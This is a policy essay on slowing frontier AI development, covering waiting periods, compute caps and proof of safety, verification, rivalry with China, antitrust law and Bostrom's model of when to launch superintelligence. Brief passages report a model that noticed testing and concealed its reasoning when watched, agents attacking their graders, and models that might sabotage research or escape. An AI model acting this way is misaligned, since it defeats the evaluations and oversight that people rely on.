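The time that a developer loses depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose research would go r times as fast with the new model as with the old one, and the wait lasts w days. During the wait, the old model does work that the new one would have done in w/r days, so the developer loses

w × (1 − 1/r) days.

| Speed of research with the new model | Days lost in a 14-day wait | Days lost in a 90-day wait |
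|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1 | 8 |
| 2 times as fast | 7 | 45 |
| 4 times as fast | 10.5 | 67.5 |

A waiting period therefore slows development only slightly if AI barely speeds up research, and much more if each model greatly helps build the next. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, makes a similar point in favour of a stricter rule, under which developers could use only models that finished training about nine months earlier. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could accept such a rule, because they would expect it to have little effect. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage AI research or shape its successor to serve the model's own aims.

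Some evidence suggests that AI already speeds up its own development. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worked inside Anthropic from August to October. According to Tech Trenches, METR found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably caused around 80% of the speed-up. But Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public report. The finding also compares the present with an earlier period, not one model with the next, so it does not give a value for r.

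A law would have to define "significantly greater capabilities". Otherwise, a developer could improve its models in many small steps and claim that none of them was large enough to require a wait.

### What Anthropic did itself

Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait begins when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier. The wait does not apply to work on alignment, security and safety. Amodei says in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that the company may lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short one prevents it from immediately using a new model to develop the next generation.

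Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but put this off until January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Amodei said the company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. He denied that any incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

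### How much time these measures would gain

The AI Futures Project estimated the effects with the AI Futures Model, its simulation of AI progress. Lifland reports how long each measure would delay two milestones: an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates their work, and an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
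|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These figures are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland says his estimate for the longer wait is highly uncertain. That estimate also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. A real law would probably start later and cover only large improvements, so it would gain less time. The 14-day estimate assumes that the wait continues throughout the period of rapid progress. The results also depend on how the group expects that period to unfold, with AI doing more and more of the research.

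The delay to pretraining does far less in the simulation, postponing the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low, but a company can still make progress during six weeks without pretraining by running experiments and improving its existing models. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right about the commercial harm, since a rival that launches six weeks earlier can win customers, even if the delay hardly affects when dangerous systems arrive.

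None of these measures comes close to providing the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. The waiting period would have to be much longer, or the capability thresholds would have to provide most of the extra time.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Also on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed two principles for common standards. The first would limit how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) exceeds human intelligence, though the limits could change as safety methods and human abilities improved. The second would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

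Amodei wants to slow down to allow time to learn how to build AI safely. Altman and Brockman favor a limit on intelligence for a different reason. They argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding, so solving alignment would not be enough to justify removing the limit.

They want competition to continue under shared rules that do not penalise the more cautious companies. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards. Han and colleagues modelled roughly this problem.

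OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model assigns a probability to the one that actually comes next. If these probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

For example, if the model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the product is 1/16, its square root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. This is about the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely tokens, and a lower perplexity means better prediction.

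International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki had proposed such limits on 22 November. Developers would promise not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone, but he did not specify the milestone or who would verify it. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), he also acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its models much more capable. The statement of 30 November did not set a number, a date or a means of enforcement.

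### Compute caps or proof of safety

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, complains that "pacing" is vague and could cover many policies. The main choice is between limiting the resources used to make models more capable and holding models back until someone shows they are safe. Amodei's capability thresholds and OpenAI's second principle both rely on proof of safety. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research and development.

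The AI Futures Project had worked out both methods in August. In its version of a cap, companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. They would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions, so a company that secretly used this share to improve its models would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors inside each company would check how it used its computing power. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data, so that outside use doesn't feed back into training.

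Under the safety-based method, independent assessors would estimate the risk of a company's work over a coming period, and the government would set a limit on that risk. AI Futures gives the example of a limit of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. If their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would reach about 40% after 17 months. AI Futures calls this limit "enormously high" and contrasts it with US aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It used the number only because its example assumed a 75% risk at full speed.

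| | Compute cap | Proof of safety |
|---|---|---|
| **What officials must judge** | How much computing power goes to each purpose | Whether the safeguards match the danger |
| **When it gains most time** | Early, while models are less capable | When the risk is greatest |
| **Reward for safer methods** | None | A company with lower risk may move faster |
| **Main weakness** | It slows safe and dangerous work equally | Assessors may be wrong or yield to pressure |

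In August, AI Futures considered requiring proof of safety better than a compute cap, if a government could run the system well. It warned that officials could use such a system to punish a company they disliked, whereas a compute cap would apply equally to every frontier company. By December, Lifland was pointing readers to the group's post *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*.

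Tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, give one reason to doubt that companies can currently prove their models are safe. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down less of its reasoning when testers told it that somebody would read that reasoning. The testers said they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A cap looks more practical for now because auditors can check how a company uses its chips without trusting a model to behave honestly in a test. But a cap only delays development, and somebody must still decide when a model is safe enough to build.

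### Can outsiders check a company's pause?

Promises to slow down are worth little to rivals who cannot verify them. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. The 14-day rule is also hard to verify. Anthropic itself decides which research counts as capabilities work and which is exempt as safety work, and Amodei did not say that anyone would check the wait or publish a record of it.

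Anthropic had also recently gone public, which gave it a reason to look cautious. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the second essay came out, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that day. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway.

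The delay was probably real. Anthropic had told investors in its October filing for the share sale that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement in the filing could have brought legal penalties, and even Tech Trenches accepts that the company moved something. This evidence does not show how much progress Anthropic gave up.

Embedded evaluators could provide better evidence because they could see the schedule and the records of which jobs used a new model. But they would need permission to report what they found, since a company can limit what the public learns, as METR's redacted report shows. A legal duty to give evaluators access and let them report breaches would be stronger than an invitation the company can withdraw. AI Futures would add protection for whistleblowers and severe penalties for cheating.

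### Companies kept releasing models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and released two more models on 9 November. ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both kept releasing advanced models after the public calls to slow down.

The companies can reply that pacing was never meant to stop them from selling finished models. A model may be released months after its training ended. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had kept Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost much of its several-month lead, and by the end of November the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Still, sales fund further training and pressure competitors to respond. The releases show that neither company was willing to leave the market while it waited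 for common rules.

Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion article, proposes slowing releases while letting development continue. It compares AI laboratories with drug companies, which may experiment freely but must prove that a medicine is safe before they sell it. But an AI model, unlike a drug, could break out of the laboratory by itself and attack another company's computers before it is released. A rule on releases would also leave a developer free to use its strongest unreleased model to build the next one. AI Futures prefers that release come first. Under its rule on older models, the public would probably get a new model before the developer could use it for AI research, and society would have more warning of what was coming.

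### Rivalry with China

The most common political objection is that China would overtake the United States during a slowdown. Amodei himself says that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On Lifland's figures, a 60–90-day waiting period would use up 3.5 to 5 months of that lead before AI could automate nearly all white-collar work. The United States would stay ahead, though only barely if the lead were at its shortest. An American slowdown of one or two years would use up the whole lead unless China also slowed down or the lead grew.

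Amodei hopes to lengthen the lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also wants stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Mowshowitz reports that Amodei's second essay backed three bills on export controls. Anthropic, which would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, partly because of earlier controls.

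The lead might also shrink by less than the length of the slowdown. AI Futures points out that Chinese companies learn from American ones, so if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. The size of this effect is unclear, and it would shrink if Chinese companies relied more on their own research.

Export controls may make China less willing to cooperate. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance. If the Chinese government believes this, it has little reason to slow down in response.

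After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, with a further exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel. It could help prevent a misunderstanding during a crisis, but agreeing to report incidents is much easier than agreeing to limit development.

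In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri rejects the assumption that dropping safety rules makes a country more secure. He argues that AI capabilities spread quickly, so a lead gained by deregulating soon disappears while the dangers remain for everyone. His argument is a good answer to a government that would abandon all oversight for speed. It is less convincing if even a short lead could give one country a decisive military advantage, as some supporters of the race fear or hope.

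Lifland goes further than Amodei and wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. The United States would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. The AI Futures plan for a joint pause of a couple of years includes measures to stop countries from cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the plan as a bit like a fairy tale, because leaders would have to set aside politics and self-interest.

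Barnett and Scher's proposal for an international halt faces the same difficulty, but that does not show that a country can make itself safe by slowing down on its own. The case for a treaty depends mostly on how long it will take to learn to align very capable AI. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland infers that Amodei expects a domestic slowdown to be enough for this, although Amodei does not say so. If one or two years were enough, the United States' lead might cover much of that time, and the country might gain the rest by protecting its chips and models. Lifland expects the work to take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has had.

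## The antitrust objection to an agreed slowdown

A slowdown agreed only among American companies would not need China's consent, but it might be illegal. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree not to compete, and a promise among rivals to develop their products more slowly looks much like such an agreement. Six days after Amodei published his September essay, four consumers filed a lawsuit based on this argument.

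### The consumers' suit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs date most of the alleged agreement to 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly backed Amodei's call within hours. As earlier evidence, the plaintiffs cite the July letter, in which AI company employees described the pressure not to slow down alone.

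Subscribers claim that the agreement makes their subscriptions less valuable. If competition would have produced a better model by spring and the companies agree to deliver it in autumn, subscribers pay for a weaker service until then.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), they also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to private agreements between the companies. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also acknowledged the danger, saying AI could kill everyone if profit-seeking companies controlled safety through private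 deals.

The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. Companies that merely behave alike do not break this part of the law. In his post of 12 September, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", but he named no speed or date, and the companies went on releasing models. Private messages between the companies could strengthen the case, if the plaintiffs get far enough to demand them.

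Proving harm may be just as hard. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent case in which consumers said that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search would otherwise have been available. AI subscribers would similarly have to show that they would otherwise have had better AI. They could cite Anthropic's delay in training its next model as lost time, but the plaintiffs themselves would call that delay legal if Anthropic decided on it alone.

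SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. The plaintiffs opposed this, Koenig (2026) reported in October in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. By mid-November, the judge had refused to separate the company, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That ruling did not settle whether the companies had made an illegal agreement.

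Four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen, had sued for the opposite reason. In November they asked a California state court to stop the same four companies, and Meta, from developing or releasing new models, according to *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* in Tom's Guide. If the groups won, the court would impose the limit, so the companies would not need to agree on one.

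### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court reads the section as covering only unreasonable restraints. The government can bring criminal charges for the worst violations, and private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses.

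The law firm Holland & Knight, in guidance for companies considering a slowdown, explains the two tests that courts apply:

- Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without examining their effects. They include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output.
- Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. This usually applies when a restriction is part of a legitimate joint project.

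An agreement to develop AI more slowly could count as a restriction on output, because it limits the quality of what companies sell and how soon they sell it. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks that if slowing down were the agreement's only purpose, a safety justification probably wouldn't make it lawful.

Two Supreme Court decisions explain this pessimism. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), a professional body had barred engineers from bidding against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act rests on the premise that competition is good, so courts cannot accept the argument that competition itself is harmful. In *Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington had jointly refused new cases until the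 city paid them more. The Court condemned the boycott outright, although better pay might have improved their clients' defence.

The engineers' argument closely resembles the case for restraining competition first, so a company that relied on the race models in court would be making the kind of argument the Supreme Court refused to consider.

A court might still choose the rule of reason, since judges have little experience with agreements about the pace of AI research and usually reserve automatic condemnation for familiar arrangements. The companies could then argue that customers will buy more AI if they trust it, which is a benefit to competition. But the rule of reason has no obvious place for the main benefit of a slowdown, which would be a lower risk of disaster for everyone, including people who have never bought an AI product.

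Competitors may also agree to delay technology for bad reasons. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using a joint research programme as cover for a conspiracy to delay pollution-control equipment. The carmakers settled without admitting the charge. AI companies that agreed to slow down would be delaying a hazard rather than a safeguard, but a judge who allowed this would need a reliable way to tell the two kinds of agreement apart.

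### Sharing findings and agreeing on dates

Companies can do a good deal together without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares safety work with sharing information about cyberattacks. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC, which enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems.

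Suppose OpenAI discovers that its agents attack the system grading them and tells Anthropic how the attack works. Anthropic can fix its own tests, and both companies still decide for themselves when to train and release their models. If they also agree that neither will release a model before March, a customer can no longer buy in January from whichever company would have been ready.

| What competitors do together | Antitrust risk |
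|---|---|
| Report a vulnerability or an attack | Low |
| Pay for joint safety research while each keeps its own schedule | Fairly low |
| Write common safety tests | Depends on who writes them and whether a model must pass before release |
| Agree to hold back any model that crosses a capability threshold without certain safeguards | High |
| Agree on release dates, computing limits or a waiting period | Highest |

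Embedded evaluators carry little antitrust risk because a company can admit them without consulting its rivals. But an evaluator who worked inside two competing companies would have to keep each one's plans from the other, or the companies could coordinate through the evaluator.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk of some joint projects, which can include experiments, testing and exchanges of research results. Congress passed the first version in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993. Courts must judge a covered project by the rule of reason. If the participants notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a plaintiff who later wins can generally recover only actual losses, not three times as much.

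But the law does not cover agreements that restrict how participants market their products, or agreements that restrict their other research, unless the research restriction is needed to protect the project's confidential information. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore set up a joint laboratory under this law to study alignment, but the law would not cover a promise not to train larger models until the laboratory had finished. The promise would not automatically be illegal, but the ordinary antitrust rules would apply, including triple damages.

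A 2004 amendment gave similar protection to organisations that develop technical standards, but not to the companies that take part in them. So moving the talks to a standards body would not protect the companies.

### The request for an exemption

Amodei had foreseen the problem in his September essay, where he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" and said that officials did not have to join the talks. Altman was less concerned about the law. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes him as welcoming federal safety requirements but saying that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

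Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption, which would let them coordinate a slowdown. It would cover far more than conversations about safety.

In September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson used the phrase "moat-digging", business slang for building barriers that keep competitors out, about companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the companies' sincerity. His suspicion is reasonable, because leading companies could gain from expensive rules and permission to coordinate even if AI were safe. But a company that truly feared a race would make the same two requests, so the requests do not show that the companies are insincere.

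Other officials were friendlier to cooperation but still saw no need for an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, promised a meeting to any frontier company with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, thought existing law could already deal with dangerous or defective products.

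These answers mostly concern the easier question of whether companies may share safety information. Kanter's assurance may be all they need to exchange test results, but it does not establish whether they may agree on a 90-day wait. Mondaq notes that a coordinated slowdown is likely to cause more concern than shared safety information. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, is similarly careful in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, saying that existing law leaves more room for "collective safety work" than the debate suggests.

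The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance on the subject. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in December the department published a memo on how companies should use AI and comply with existing laws, and said it would not be a "general regulator" of AI development or deployment. The department is therefore unlikely to volunteer to supervise a slowdown.

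Guidance would also protect companies less than Amodei's word "waiver" implies:

| Route | What companies would get | Protection from private suits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency guidance** | A general account of what officials expect to challenge | None directly, though courts may find it persuasive |
| **Business review letter** | The Justice Department's view of one specific plan | None directly |
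| **Notice under the 1984 law** | The rule of reason and lower damages, for covered projects | Partial |
| **Exemption passed by Congress** | Immunity for the conduct it describes | Full, within its terms |
| **Law that sets the limit itself** | A duty that each company obeys separately | Little need for any, since no agreement is involved |

Even if Ferguson and Woodward had approved a slowdown, the four subscribers could still have sued. An agency cannot create an antitrust exemption, though it can explain one that Congress has created, as the FTC did in January 2025 for workers who organise together.

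American permission would also not be enough for companies that sell worldwide. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that the EU's current enforcer sees competition as one protection against AI risk, although she also raised concerns about the need to regulate the companies.

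### What the Chamber of Commerce's experts said

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether the law should treat an agreed slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) prints their answers without names. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help.

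One contributor recalled a "long history" of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that harmed competition. In a famous case from the 1980s, for example, makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a proposal to allow plastic conduit. They raised safety concerns about plastic, but it would also have replaced the steel conduit they sold.

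Another contributor rejected an antitrust exemption, arguing that AI developers had already shown they lack the incentives to keep people safe. This contributor wanted the government to regulate frontier models in advance. The proposal has similar aims to restraining competition first, but it gives companies no say in how much restraint to accept.

The most important disagreement was about whether courts can weigh safety benefits in an antitrust case. Several experts trusted the rule of reason to separate genuine cooperation from a cartel. One replied that judges and agencies would then have to weigh lost competition against a different kind of benefit, which they are badly placed to do and which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids. If that is right, the popular answer of issuing guidance without an exemption works for research and shared warnings but leaves a real slowdown illegal.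 This expert favoured guidance anyway, because officials can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce chose the contributors and framed the two options, so the exchange shows the range of expert opinion better than it shows how common each view is. At least one contributor thought any explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance to prevent a "slippery slope".

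### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

The economic objection is that a slowdown would favour the companies already ahead. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* reports several versions of it. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, said that if the industry froze, whoever had the strongest model today would dominate the market. He estimates that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said a private slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of companies that already have the most computing power, capital and distribution. Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, said people should be sceptical whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its position.

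Cohere, Perplexity and the institute all have something to gain from this argument. Cohere and Perplexity compete with the leading companies for customers. The institute has backing from the United Arab Emirates and develops open-source AI tools, so a freeze would leave it with a weaker product. Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner rather than a competitor, warned that smaller companies locked out of a market end up selling themselves to a leader or closing. NPR discloses that it receives financial support from Anthropic, although its article mostly reports the views of Anthropic's critics.

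Whether they are right depends on the rule. Suppose a smaller company is six months behind the leader, as Bellamy estimates, and that both would progress at the same speed without the rule. The gap below is in months of progress at normal speed.

| Rule | Gap after six months | When the smaller company catches up |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6 | Never |
| Everyone stops | 6 | Never, while the rule lasts |
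| Everyone works at half speed | 6 | Never, while the rule lasts |
| Only the leader works at half speed | 3 | After 12 months |
| Nobody may pass the leader's present level | 0 | After 6 months |

A freeze preserves the gap between companies, but so does an open race between equally fast ones. The freeze also denies the smaller company the chance to be faster. If everyone works at half speed, the smaller company needs twelve months instead of six to match the leader's present model, and the leader can sell that model for longer without an equal competitor. So Bellamy has a good case against a freeze or a uniform slowdown, but his argument fails against a limit that applies only at the frontier, which would help his institute catch up.

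Many of the 2026 proposals are of this second kind, because their thresholds and waiting periods apply to the most capable models. Frosst's point still applies, since a company that reaches the same capability may still have fewer customers and less computing power. Smaller companies that learn from the leaders' models would also have less to learn from. Fixed costs would also take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If outside evaluation cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.02% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion and 10% of the revenue of one earning $100 million. A spending threshold like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest would exempt the smaller company.

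However, helping smaller companies catch up creates a safety risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. A ceiling that brings five companies to the same level is safe while it is enforced, but if enforcement fails, all five resume the race with no one ahead. Governments that wanted both open competition and restraint would therefore need to be more confident of enforcement than governments willing to let a few companies stay ahead.

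### What has to come first

Without any new law, a company can delay its own training, admit evaluators and publish what it learns about dangerous behaviour. It can also join rivals in lobbying for limits on everyone, since the Supreme Court protects joint lobbying from antitrust claims. It should be more careful about promising in public to slow down if its rivals do. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to signal that the company would end a price war if its only major rival cooperated. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, although the rival had not accepted.

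Supervised talks could go somewhat further. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Officials in the room could stop a discussion of test results from turning into one about release dates. The Defense Production Act provides a precedent, as it gave companies that joined a government-sponsored agreement a defence against antitrust claims. The federal emergency agency used the act in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. But Congress created that defence. Without a similar law, supervision would reduce the risk of abuse but leave the companies open to suits like the consumers'.

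Companies therefore need legislation before they can agree on pace without serious legal risk. They would also need it to enforce the agreement, because American courts do not enforce illegal contracts. If OpenAI broke a private promise to wait 90 days, Anthropic could not sue, and the race models suggest that some company would be tempted to break it. Han and colleagues' voluntary agreement, which depends on a regulator punishing companies that break their word, would also need a statute.

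Congress could meet that need with an exemption or by setting the limit itself. A statutory limit would bind companies that do not want to slow down, such as Meta, and legislators could openly exempt smaller developers instead of leaving the leading companies to decide whom to invite. It would also answer the consumers' complaint, since they object only to private restraint. Companies might still shape the law to suit themselves, which is Ferguson's other worry, but Cohere, Perplexity and consumer groups could argue against them during the legislative process.

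Rules on uses do not face this obstacle. Each operator of a companion chatbot can follow California's law without asking what its competitors will do. Those who want to restrain competition first can reply that Congress should then pass the limit now. But the president opposes a slowdown, so for some time the companies may be able to rely only on separate delays and shared safety research.

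## What delay costs: Bostrom's estimate and the replies

The subscribers who sued over a slowdown complained that they would be paying for a weaker chatbot. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has warned about human extinction for more than twenty years, thinks delay could do far more harm than that. About 170,000 people die every day, and in the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that a well-aligned superintelligence could cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. He still thinks superintelligence might kill everyone, so he considers how much of that risk people should accept and how long they should wait for it to fall.

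### Now or never

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of everyone alive, but the loss of later generations adds nothing to the harm. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts people who might live in the future, for later work.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average, roughly the world's life expectancy at birth minus its median age. With it, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

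(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97%. Bostrom compares this to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

The limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Launching superintelligence also looks better when the alternative is never launching it than it would against most proposals for restraint. Amodei wants an extra year or two, and even people who want a long halt often expect to build superintelligence eventually.

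### How long to wait

Bostrom therefore also calculates the best time to launch. He assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. At 10% a year, for example, a risk of 50% falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. Meanwhile people go on dying at the ordinary rate. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

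Here m₀ is the present yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the speed of safety progress as a continuous rate. The numerator is the amount by which a successful launch would lower the yearly death rate. The denominator, multiplied by the current launch risk, is the benefit of waiting a year. The denominator includes m₀ because some people who die during the wait would have died in a failed launch anyway.

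With safety progress of 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 19%. If the risk starts below 19%, the best choice in the model is to launch at once. The table gives the best delays calculated from the formula.

| Risk at the start | 1% of risk removed a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
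| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

Long delays make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety research makes slow but useful progress. If the research is very productive, the danger soon falls and a long wait is unnecessary. If it achieves almost nothing, waiting mostly lets people die of other causes, unless the danger is extreme.

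Bostrom also considers the effect of discounting future years, which reduces the value of living for centuries and so favours a longer wait. In the case with 50% risk and 10% progress, a discount rate of 3% raises the best delay from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best delay falls to 6.7 years, because a person who discounts the future wants the better life soon. Even an unlimited improvement would leave a delay of 3.6 years, since people must survive the launch to enjoy it.

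Many people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom allows for this by counting each extra year for less than the one before, which lengthens most of the waits.

The best date also differs between people. It is earlier for the old and the sick, who have less time to wait, and for people whose lives are bad, who have less to lose. In the same case, with no discounting and no improvement in quality of life, the best wait under the formula is about 4 months for someone with 10 years left and almost 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore usually favour an earlier launch.

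### Fast at first, then a pause

In the models so far, somebody could launch superintelligence today, and safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom then divides the future into two phases. In the first, researchers can study only weaker systems and have to guess which methods will still work later. The second begins once a system is capable enough to launch. Researchers can then test that system and use it in their own work. For that reason, he expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress afterwards.

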